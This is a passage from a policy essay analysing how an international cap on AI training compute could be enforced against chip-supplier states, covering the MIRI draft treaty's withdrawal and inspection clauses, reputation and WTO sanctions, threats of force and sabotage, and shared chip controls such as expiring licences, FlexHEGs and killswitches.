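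The American threat did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States took five years to go from accusation to withdrawal, which gave Russia plenty of time to benefit from the breach. Russian leaders had also complained for years that the treaty bound their country while its neighbours could build such missiles freely. If they were content to see the treaty end, its collapse hardly punished them, and in the game their x was close to 3 or above it.

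The United States had its own reasons to leave the INF Treaty, which stopped it from matching China's land-based missiles. This made its threat to leave credible, but it also gave Russia less reason to think that complying would save the treaty. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States got its way without leaving the ABM Treaty.

### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left the treaty to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. Article XV of their draft has the usual supreme-interests clause with 12 months' notice, but adds a condition that they say goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. During the notice period, the leaving state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place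 outside its territory that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

This condition would weaken a state that left in response to a breach. For example, if the United States exceeded the cap and China gave notice that it was leaving, China would have to spend a year dismantling its own AI industry to comply with Article XV, while the United States kept its chips.

China might instead suspend its obligations under Article 60, which does not require it to give up anything. American lawyers could reply that the draft's dispute procedure should come first, because Article 60 does not override a treaty's provisions on breach. Under that procedure, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the Executive Council decides whether a violation has occurred, and the United States is a member.

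A supplier state would lose a great deal by obeying the condition. Taiwan would have to ship out or disable the machines in TSMC's plants, and the world would lose most of its supply of advanced processors. The other parties might not want to insist on this, since they would also need chips for permitted uses. If ASML's own machines counted as chipmaking equipment, a Dutch departure could halt the supply of EUV machines to everyone. The United States would have to give up most of the world's AI computing power.

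The United States and China together might force one of the smaller suppliers to comply by threatening its trade or, for Taiwan and South Korea, its security. Nobody could force the United States in the same way. Article XV does not suspend a leaving member's seat on the Council, so during the notice period the American government could veto any destination proposed for its chips.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same withdrawal article but a different council. The council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. The United States could lose a vote there, but the other members would still need American cooperation to collect the chips.

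Scher and colleagues admit that it is difficult to create effective barriers to withdrawal. They give the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. The Security Council could not even impose such sanctions on the United States or China, because either could veto them.

The penalty for ignoring Article XV therefore has to come from elsewhere. Scher and colleagues mention chip locks that other states could control, but leave them out of the draft in favour of what they call "minimal deterrence methods". Their draft relies on the threat of sanctions and, as a last resort, of force against a state that leaves and appears to be building superintelligence.

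## Reputation, sanctions and the threat of force

A bad reputation, trade sanctions and military force can all hurt a state that makes its own chips, so they count towards R in the deterrence inequality. According to the political scientist Thompson, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that selfish states often obey international law because they fear that other states will stop cooperating in return, punish them, or no longer trust them as partners. Losing that trust is the mildest of the penalties that don't require control of chips.

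### How a breach damages a reputation

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) argues that a state known for keeping its word gets more in negotiations because its promises are worth more. If it breaks a treaty, other governments offer less for its next promise. The prospect of that loss gives it a reason to comply even if nobody retaliates.

The size of the loss depends on what others expected. Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, since it was never going to. In Guzman's model, other governments know what a state gives up by complying. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if this costs it no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower amount Y. For a compute cap, the cost of complying is the gain the state forgoes. With illustrative values of 10 for X and 5 for Y, the model works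 like this:

| Gain from breaking the cap | What other governments expect | Effect of a breach on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any state will comply | Damages it |
| 7 | Only a state with a good reputation will comply | Damages a good reputation, leaves a bad one unchanged |
| 12 | Any state will break the cap | None |

The last row is a problem for a compute cap. If governments believed that superintelligence would bring enormous power, they would expect any state close to building it to break the cap. A breach would therefore hardly change their opinion of the violator, and reputation would do little to deter the states most tempted to break the cap. Guzman claims only that reputation can tip a close decision, and he accepts that other interests override the law more often in national security than in trade.

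### Divided reputations and short-lived governments

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that a state has a single reputation. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation cared mainly about the record that affected them. NATO's members had also stayed united against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade.

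In their theory, the burden of keeping a treaty rises and falls, and a state breaks the treaty when the burden outweighs the benefit. A state therefore breaks the treaties it values least first. Other governments can learn from a breach only about agreements that face similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. If the United States broke a compute cap, other governments would learn little about whether it would keep a fishing treaty, but more about whether it would keep another limit on military technology. They would learn most if American leaders had called the cap vital to national survival and broken it anyway.

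Guzman replies that divided reputations can make the law more effective in some fields. If a country's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted a series of AI agreements would have a strong reason to keep the first. But a government that broke the cap to build superintelligence might not expect to need any more agreements.

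Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, makes the different objection that the reputation belongs to the state, but the government deciding whether to comply lasts for a much shorter time. If a breach would harm a country equally each year for twenty years, a government with two years left in office might count only two years of that harm. An American president may also care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than when seeking re-election.

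A change of government can also repair the damage. If other countries blame a breach on one administration, its successor can recover their trust fairly easily. Recovery takes longer if they blame American voters, and longest if they blame a constitution that gives presidents wide freedom in foreign affairs. In that last case, however, an individual president can do little to improve the country's reputation and has less reason to try.

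Brewster also argues that excluding a violator defeats the purpose of a treaty that needs wide participation. Members of the Kyoto Protocol would not bar a country from the next climate agreement for missing its emissions target, because they would still need it to cut emissions. The parties to a compute cap would similarly want the United States in any later AI treaty, even if it had broken the cap.

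Governments could instead retaliate in another field, but Downs and Jones regard this as coercion. A government that merely distrusted a violator would reduce cooperation where it had the most to lose from another breach, whereas one trying to change the violator's behaviour would reduce cooperation where the violator had the most to lose. If the European Union taxed American whiskey over a training run, for example, it would be imposing a sanction and would have to bear the costs.

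Reputation still has some influence despite these objections, but nobody can say how much. Brewster points out that President George W. Bush's steel tariffs of 2002 could count either as evidence that the United States disregarded treaties in general or as an exception for a politically sensitive industry. Because reputation theory fits both readings, it cannot provide a value for R.

### When buyers doubt a supplier

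Governments may distrust a powerful state and still need it. South Korea would not give up American military protection just because the United States had exceeded a compute cap, and a cloud company that had built its services around Nvidia's chips could not replace them quickly. Over time, though, buyers could become less dependent by designing their own chips, ordering from several countries, or paying for new factories outside the violator's control.

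A broken cap would give them good reason to do so. Under Downs and Jones's test, buyers should worry about supply if the pressure that led to the breach could also interrupt deliveries. A government racing to train the largest models would want as many chips as possible, so it might well restrict exports. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign customers' access to Anthropic's best models, and in November it extended its control to American chips that those customers had owned for years.

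The cost to the supplier depends on what else its customers can buy. Huawei makes too few chips for many buyers to leave Nvidia soon, and only ASML makes EUV machines. The supplier would probably lose sales gradually over many years, mostly after the government responsible had left office. The lost sales might worry Dutch and Taiwanese leaders more than American ones, because ASML and TSMC make most of their sales abroad.

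A treaty could make a breach more damaging to a state's reputation by defining breaches precisely and having an independent body announce them. Brewster (2013) describes the usual view that a formal ruling does more damage than an accusation, because a tribunal establishes the breach with authority and publicises it. She argues that formal remedies can also displace reputational ones, because a government that accepts the remedy a tribunal has set may seem to have settled the matter.

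### Two trade cases against the United States

If a country loses a World Trade Organization case and does not change its policy, the winner may suspend some of its own trade obligations towards the loser, usually by raising tariffs. The value of the suspension cannot exceed the harm to the winner's trade, so a country that trades little can impose only a small penalty.

In the internet gambling case, Antigua requested $3.4 billion a year and the United States proposed $500,000. The 2007 award was $21 million a year. It covered intellectual-property rights because tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua more than the United States. In 2013, after the WTO gave its final authorisation, Antigua considered a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners, but did not open one. In 2018 it complained that it had still received no compensation.

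Brazil did better with its 2002 complaint that American subsidies were depressing the price of cotton. A WTO panel largely agreed in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service, Brazil asked to impose $3 billion in retaliation. The arbitrators instead gave it a formula, under which it announced measures worth up to $829.3 million for the year from April 2010. Of this, $268.3 million could fall outside trade in goods, for example on American patents and copyrights. Brazil had asked for that option because tariffs would have made imports more expensive for its own manufacturers and consumers.

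Brazil never used its right to retaliate. In April 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, about 18 percent of the annual retaliation Brazil had announced. The United States stopped paying in October 2013, after nearly $496 million. A year later Brazil gave up the right in return for a final $300 million and some changes to American policy. The payments came to about $796 million over four and a half years, slightly less than one year of the retaliation they replaced.

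| | Antigua | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation requested | $3.4 billion a year | $3 billion |
| Retaliation allowed | $21 million a year | Up to $829.3 million in the first year |
| Retaliation carried out | None by 2018 | None |
| Paid by the United States | None by 2018 | About $796 million |

The threat had some effect on American policy. Congress ended one cotton subsidy in 2006, and in 2014 it replaced the main price and income support for cotton with an insurance scheme that farmers had to pay into. USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014), an announcement from the American trade negotiators' office, describes the settlement as protecting hundreds of millions of dollars of exports. Unlike Antigua's market, Brazil's was evidently large enough to worry American exporters.

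But the United States also found ways to shrink the penalty. The formula for Brazil's retaliation depended heavily on American guarantees for loans from Brazilian banks to importers in Brazil. In 2010 American officials excluded Brazilian banks from the guarantee programme and disqualified Brazil as a destination for exports under it. This reduced the amount of retaliation Brazil was allowed, even though total use of the guarantees had risen since 2008. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) considered the early American concession on guarantees very small, because most cotton subsidies took other forms.

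The settlement also did little for anyone else. Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* notes that the WTO has no public prosecutor, so the United States only had to satisfy Brazil. The other countries with a large stake in cotton were poor African ones, and bringing a case would have been expensive and politically difficult for them. Under a compute cap, a violator might pay off the one or two states able to punish it, leaving everyone else exposed to the danger.

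Even with a stronger complainant, WTO rules would be a poor model for a cap. They base authorised retaliation on the complainant's loss rather than the violator's gain. Retaliation also applies only from the ruling onwards and ends when the offending policy does. Brazil waited eight years for its first payment, far longer than a training run takes.

### The American veto

Under the MIRI draft, governments would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before any use of force. A government can impose the first three on its own, but the American veto would block an appeal to the Security Council.

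In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and that it owed Nicaragua reparations. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, claiming that the court had no jurisdiction. The UN Charter lets the winner of a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua did so. In October eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it.

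The UN General Assembly then passed a similar resolution by 94 votes to 3, but had no power to enforce it. The United States never paid the reparations. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations with Washington, dropped the case.

No other supplier state has a veto, but the United States could use its own to shield them.

### What a large bloc could do

The European Union can do far more than Antigua because its market matters to many American companies. In 2002 the WTO allowed it to impose about $4 billion a year, nearly 200 times Antigua's award, in retaliation for an American tax break for exporters. It began charging extra tariffs in March 2004 and raised them every month, and Congress repealed the tax break that October.

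Bush withdrew his steel tariffs in December 2003 after the EU threatened retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including goods from states that mattered in the coming election. So the US government gives way to retaliation if the other side is large enough and the policy is not worth the lost exports. A lead in AI might be worth far more to it than a tax break.

A bloc can also choose penalties that do limited damage at home. The EU could exclude American companies from government contracts or restrict the digital services they sell in Europe. It could also forbid European businesses to use any model trained in breach of the cap. Such a ban would directly reduce the commercial gain from the breach, whereas a tariff on an unrelated product only adds a cost. But it would not affect a model that the American government wanted for its armed forces.

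The EU's behaviour in 2025 suggests it might not use this power. It prepared retaliation against President Trump's tariffs but suspended it, then accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. European governments wanted to avoid a wider trade war and still needed American support for their own defence and for Ukraine. A treaty could make it harder to back down by requiring all parties to impose agreed sanctions as soon as an independent body confirmed a breach, though each government would still have to carry them out.

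### Force under the MIRI draft

If sanctions fail, Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A party may take them against another party or an outsider if it has credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. They would probably not be allowed against a company that slightly exceeded the cap while training a medical model.

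The article requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although a government may skip the earlier steps in an emergency. The action must avoid harm to civilians where practical, and it may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and keep to them. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

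The Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards, so a party can act on its own reading of the evidence. Scher and colleagues hope the draft's dispute procedure is quick enough that governments will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The review is also a weak safeguard if the United States or China attacks a third country on poor evidence, because either could probably use its Council seat to block a finding against itself.

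The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Governments disagree about how far the right covers attacks that have not yet happened. The parties could agree among themselves to interpret it broadly, but the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

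Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force because they consider it central to the agreement. Penalties short of force might not deter a government that wrongly thought superintelligence would benefit it. Scher and colleagues cite the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states will use force to stop dangerous programmes, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

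### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a similar threat exists without any treaty. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

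The argument begins with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which could harm everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the first state's survival, so it has a strong reason to sabotage the project. Data centres are large and vulnerable to both covert interference and open strikes. Each side should therefore expect its own bid for dominance to fail and refrain from making one. To keep this balance stable, the three recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to avoid false alarms.

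Sabotage deters differently from sanctions because it can take away the gain as well as adding a cost. Let k be the chance that a rival that detects the breach stops it in time. The violator then keeps its gain with probability 1 − pk, and the threat deters it if:

p(qS + R) ≥ G(1 − pk)

In the earlier example, the self-sufficient supplier had S = 0, R = 4 and G = 10, and others would detect its breach with probability p = 0.8. The left side is then 3.2, so k must be at least 0.85. If G were 20, even certain success after detection would not be enough, because one breach in five would still go undetected.

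Critics doubt that a rival could detect a breach so reliably. A state may get close to superintelligence through better algorithms rather than a visibly larger data centre, and nobody knows which step would be decisive. Rivals may therefore act too late if they wait for clear proof, or attack a harmless project if they don't. A compute cap would give them a measurable limit to watch, but exceeding a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would not by itself show that a project was dangerous enough to attack.

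Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Developers can copy a trained model to another site and spread later training across several places, and governments that expect attacks will protect their data centres better. If the target can repair the damage within months, its rivals will have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would give the target a stronger reason to hide its work.

The comparison with the Cold War has limits as well. A nuclear power deters an attack by keeping enough weapons to retaliate after it. A state that relies on sabotage must act before its rival finishes, without knowing for certain how close the rival is, so both sides have an incentive to strike early. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that deterrence does not need certainty, because a serious risk of losing an expensive project might be enough. That is more plausible for a company hoping for profit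 than for a government that thinks its survival depends on winning.

### Threatening a nuclear-armed supplier

The United States is the only supplier state with nuclear weapons. Few countries could openly threaten its data centres, because any country that did would have to deter or survive the American response. China and Russia have nuclear forces that could devastate the United States in return. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, but both are American allies, and Britain relies on American missiles to carry its warheads. If the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea made such a threat, they would be threatening the country that protects them.

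More states could attempt covert cyber sabotage, which costs less and may be hard to trace. An untraceable attack might delay a project, but it does not give the victim a clear warning of what will happen if they continue. If American investigators identified the attacker, a country without nuclear weapons would be very vulnerable to retaliation.

Even a limited attack by China or Russia could escalate. American data centres serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as AI developers, so officials in Washington might see an attack on one as the start of a wider war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review reserved the option of a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack on the country's population or infrastructure. China could publish its limited aims, as Article XII requires, but American leaders would have to decide whether to believe it while the attack was under way. The United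 States would also have broken the treaty already, so China would have little reason to trust an American promise not to retaliate.

The prospect of such a war might deter an American breach, but it would also discourage China from carrying out its threat. China would probably take the risk only if it believed that an American superintelligence was close and that losing the race would be about as bad as a nuclear war. It would more likely respond to a smaller breach with trade measures or larger training runs of its own.

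The other suppliers have no nuclear weapons, but attacking them could still lead to war between nuclear powers. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, and the United States has a defence treaty with South Korea. The United States has no such treaty with Taiwan, but might defend it anyway. If Taiwan broke the cap, China could strike a Taiwanese chip plant and claim to be acting under Article XII. The article forbids annexation, but China already claims Taiwan as its territory, so other governments would have reason to doubt that the strike was meant only to enforce the cap.

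## Inspection rights and shared control over chips

Sanctions and military strikes both depend on evidence, and inspecting a suspected site is one of the best ways to get it. In the deterrence inequality, p(qS + R) ≥ G, inspections raise p, the chance that others catch a breach, but they do not by themselves impose any loss on the violator. Their value against a supplier state therefore depends on who can demand an inspection, who can block it, and what other governments can do with the findings.

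Some proposals would go further and put chips and chipmaking machines under shared control, so that no state could use or move its own without the consent of others. This would raise S, the violator's loss of computing power, even for a state that makes its own chips.

### Inspections under the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor declared clusters continuously, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Article X also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected undeclared sites at another party's request.

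Any party with credible information may ask for a challenge inspection. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, considers the evidence and must approve the inspection by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting and the inspected state must accept the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of people approved in advance. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

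Because approval requires consensus, the United States or China could block any challenge inspection on its own territory. No clause requires a Council member to abstain when its own conduct is in question. The Council also has no deadline for deciding, so a member could delay the decision.

The same problem applies to finding a violation. Article XI lets the Council respond to a violation by ordering extra monitoring, requiring the state to give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending the use of force, but it does not say how the Council decides that one has occurred. The general rule in Article III, which requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, seems to apply, so the Council could find the United States in breach only if the United States agreed.

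An abstention rule would not solve this while the Council has two members. If the accused had to abstain, its accuser would decide the case alone, and neither government is likely to accept that. The rule would make sense only on a larger Council. The UN Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but members have mostly ignored this requirement.

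Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this power because they expect any agreement to reflect how much each state matters to AI development, and because a smaller Council can act faster. The veto also makes it easier for the two governments to join, but it mainly disadvantages other countries. If the Netherlands suspected a hidden American cluster, it could ask for an inspection, but it would have no vote and no right to see the monitoring data that the United States and China receive.

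The veto restrains the United States, rather than protecting it, for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. These runs need both countries' approval, so China can block an American one. For challenge inspections, a refusal blocks the investigation instead. The draft is therefore much stricter about activities a state declares than about those it hides.

The parties could gather other evidence without a vote. They would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, or hide their activities from it. They would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers, whose confidentiality agreements would be unenforceable. An American engineer could reveal a secret training run to China or the Netherlands even if the United States blocked every inspection.

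### The rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention uses the opposite voting rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. When a party requests a challenge inspection, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. Three quarters of all members must vote to do so, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion may vote.

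| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Votes needed to stop an inspection | One member | 31 of 41 members |
| Do the two states concerned vote? | Yes, if they are members | No |
| Time allowed before access to the site | 24 hours from the Council's decision | Up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country |
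| Votes needed to find a breach | Apparently all members | 28 of 41 members |

If both states concerned had seats on the Council, the suspected state would need votes from 31 of the other 39 members, or almost 80 percent. Even the United States would struggle to get that many within 12 hours.

Once inspectors arrive, the convention's managed access procedure lets the inspected state cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict which rooms they enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concern in some other way. A similar procedure could protect the parameters of an AI model or the contents of a military database. The convention's delay of four and a half days before access would be a greater problem for AI, because by the earlier arithmetic, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The chips themselves would be hard to remove unseen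 during the delay.

After an inspection, the Council reviews the report and can reach a finding by a two-thirds majority. The inspected state may take part, but its vote alone cannot block the decision. The consequences are fairly modest. The conference of all the parties can suspend a state's rights within the organisation, recommend collective measures, and refer grave cases to the UN, where the United States has a veto. In 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The suspension embarrassed Syria but did not remove any of its weapons.

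### How the United States has treated the convention

A good voting rule does not force a powerful government to admit inspectors. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that it may threaten national security. The convention gives no state this right, and under general treaty law a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. But inspectors would have no way to enter a facility if the United States refused.

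Scher and colleagues cite the same law as a precedent for making private companies comply with a treaty. The law did make companies comply, but American chemical companies only began filing the required declarations in 2000, three years after the convention took effect. The Senate had also approved the convention on the condition that no samples leave the country for analysis, so foreign laboratories could not check them.

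Nobody has tested the President's power to refuse a challenge inspection, because no party had requested one by 2025. The United States has accused several countries of violating the convention, including Russia and Iran, but has not requested an inspection of any of them. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, but did not request an inspection in Russia. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence and may prompt a request against itself. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence.

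The United States has also put pressure on the OPCW itself. The organisation's members had unanimously reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, but in 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the US government was preparing for war. After a motion against him failed in the Executive Council, the United States called a special conference, which dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States paid about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and members feared for its survival. An international labour tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return.

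A cap's technical body would be at least as exposed. Under the MIRI draft, Executive Council members pay for the regular budget, appoint the director-general and can recall that person. Recall seems to require consensus, so Washington could not remove a director-general without Beijing's agreement. But Washington could still veto the technical body's decisions.

The United States has accepted intrusive inspections when it received the same rights in return. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could each make 20 short-notice visits a year during the first three years. No council had to approve the visits, but they were limited to sites named in the treaty. A compute cap could give the United States and China a similar annual quota and let them inspect undeclared sites as well. Twenty visits would help only if intelligence had narrowed the search. They would have a 1 percent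 chance of including the right site if there were 2,000 possible sites and no clues, and a 50 percent chance if there were 40 plausible ones.

Demanding an inspection can also escalate a crisis. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, acting partly on American intelligence, demanded access to two North Korean sites it suspected of hiding evidence of plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended the decision.

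### What a refusal or an inspection would prove

A blocked inspection still tells other governments something. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that the United States is hiding a forbidden cluster. They expect it to refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time if it is guilty and 30 percent of the time if it is innocent. After a refusal, the probability of guilt rises to 43 percent:

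(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

If the United States would refuse 80 percent of the time even when innocent, to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only to 22 percent, so governments would learn almost nothing from it. A law like the one from 1998 therefore protects a guilty government both by keeping inspectors out and by giving it an innocent reason to refuse them.

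Inspecting a declared data centre raises a different difficulty, because the owner is allowed to have the thousands of chips that inspectors would find there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI study, describes one solution, called "compute accounting". The operator records what every chip does, and inspectors check samples of the records to see whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a large training run.

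At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the forbidden run would use less than 0.4 percent of them. On a cluster of a million H100-equivalents, it would use 0.04 percent. Inspectors could plausibly rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP this way, but they would need almost perfect records to rule out one of 10^24 FLOP.

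Another approach is to make the hardware unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising options is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips that answer users' questions mainly receive and send text, while chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one full set of updates might take up a trillion bytes. A link carrying a million bytes a second could handle a great deal of text but would need more than eleven days to send one set of updates, and training requires many thousands of sets.

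Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a slow connection to everything else. This arrangement would need only small changes to existing equipment, along with inspectors to check the cables. It would work better against very large runs than against small ones, because 128 H100s could complete 10^24 FLOP in about three months. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication between chips. And a government that expelled the inspectors could restore the fast connections.

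### Licences that expire

If a chip needed regular permission from several countries to keep working, those countries could cut off a supplier state from chips it already owned. The licensing system that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity that nobody can easily copy, and a lock that recognises the digital signatures of the participating governments.
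2. The governments sign a licence that allows the chip to operate until a certain date, or for a certain number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signatures and runs.
4. Before the licence expires, the owner asks for another. If too few governments sign it, the chip stops.

Each government would keep its own signing key, and no government could produce a valid licence alone. Unlike an embargo, a cut-off through licences can happen if some governments do nothing.

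The number of signatures required makes a large difference. In an earlier example, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea each had an 80 percent chance of joining a cut-off against the United States, and the chance that all four would do so was 41 percent. Suppose these four and the United States issue the licences, and each of the four also has a 2 percent chance every year of withholding its signature for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. If they decide independently, the results are:

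| Signatures required | Chance that an American breach leads to a cut-off | Yearly chance of a cut-off without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 99.8 percent | 7.8 percent |
| Four of five | 97 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Three of five | 82 percent | 0.003 percent |

On these illustrative numbers, requiring four signatures looks best, because a cut-off then takes two refusals and no single government could shut down American data centres. To avoid a cut-off, the United States would have to win over three of the other four governments. Their decisions would not really be independent, though, because the United States could threaten all four at once. Refusing to sign would cost them fewer sales than an embargo but could provoke the same retaliation. China would also demand its own key, since it has no reason to trust four partners of the United States to punish it.

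Licences could not prevent a first breach of a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP. If a government started a forbidden run on the day its licences were renewed, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP before a 30-day licence expired. Even a one-day licence would allow nearly 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The threat of non-renewal works better against a project that needs many months of computing. Shorter licences would reduce the head start, but they would make it more likely that a technical fault or a delay at the ministry would shut down a hospital's computers.

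### Chips that enforce rules themselves

A more ambitious design would build the treaty's rules into the hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the operator's declared work. It could also prevent the chip from joining a forbidden cluster by controlling which other chips it can communicate with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

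The processor would appeal to both governments because it could confirm that a chip had followed the rules without revealing secret data or the details of a model. They could also change the rules later without replacing the hardware. They would have to agree on who may change them, since a state that controlled the updates could loosen its own limits or tighten everyone else's. An obvious solution is to require several signatures for each update, as with licences.

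Mechanisms like FlexHEG are not ready to use, which is a serious obstacle. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They warned that most of the verification methods they had studied needed years of research, but said that ordinary inspections could begin at once. About a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms. They thought that versions able to withstand a capable government would take another two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be possible within months.

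Publications from 2026 do not suggest that anyone has closed the gap. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) still calls for faster development of verification technology for use between governments that distrust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides the available methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. It concludes that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

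Installing the locks would take more time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with strong built-in security would take about four years to come into use. They hope that engineers could add devices to existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. If only new chips had locks and the world's stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, locked chips would make up about 62 percent of the total after one year and 85 percent after two. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of chips outside the system, not their share of the total. The United States would still own millions of older chips that no other government could switch off.

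Both sides would also have to trust the lock. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained hidden controls and argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack them. A lock agreed by treaty would be open to inspection, unlike a secret one, but any weakness in it could affect millions of chips at once.

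### Remote deactivation

Article VII of the MIRI draft lists a simpler form of shared control among its possible monitoring methods. The technical body could require equipment that lets the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. The Council would hold the keys, and the general consensus rule would presumably govern their use. The United States could therefore veto both the technical body's proposal to require the equipment and any later order to shut down American chips.

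Separate switches would avoid this problem. As an alternative to their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's clusters. Either government could then permanently disable the other's chips without a vote. This is the only arrangement in their paper that would let one government directly remove most of the other's computing power without a military attack.

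A shutdown switch would also be very dangerous in a crisis, since the same data centres may serve banks and the armed forces. Either government might use its switch in a war that had nothing to do with AI, or use it first because it feared the other was about to do so. Reversible shutdowns would reduce the harm from a mistake, but a violator could recover from them more easily. A switch is also less reliable than an expiring licence, because a licence runs out even if the owner stops cooperating, while a shutdown order has to reach the chip and work.

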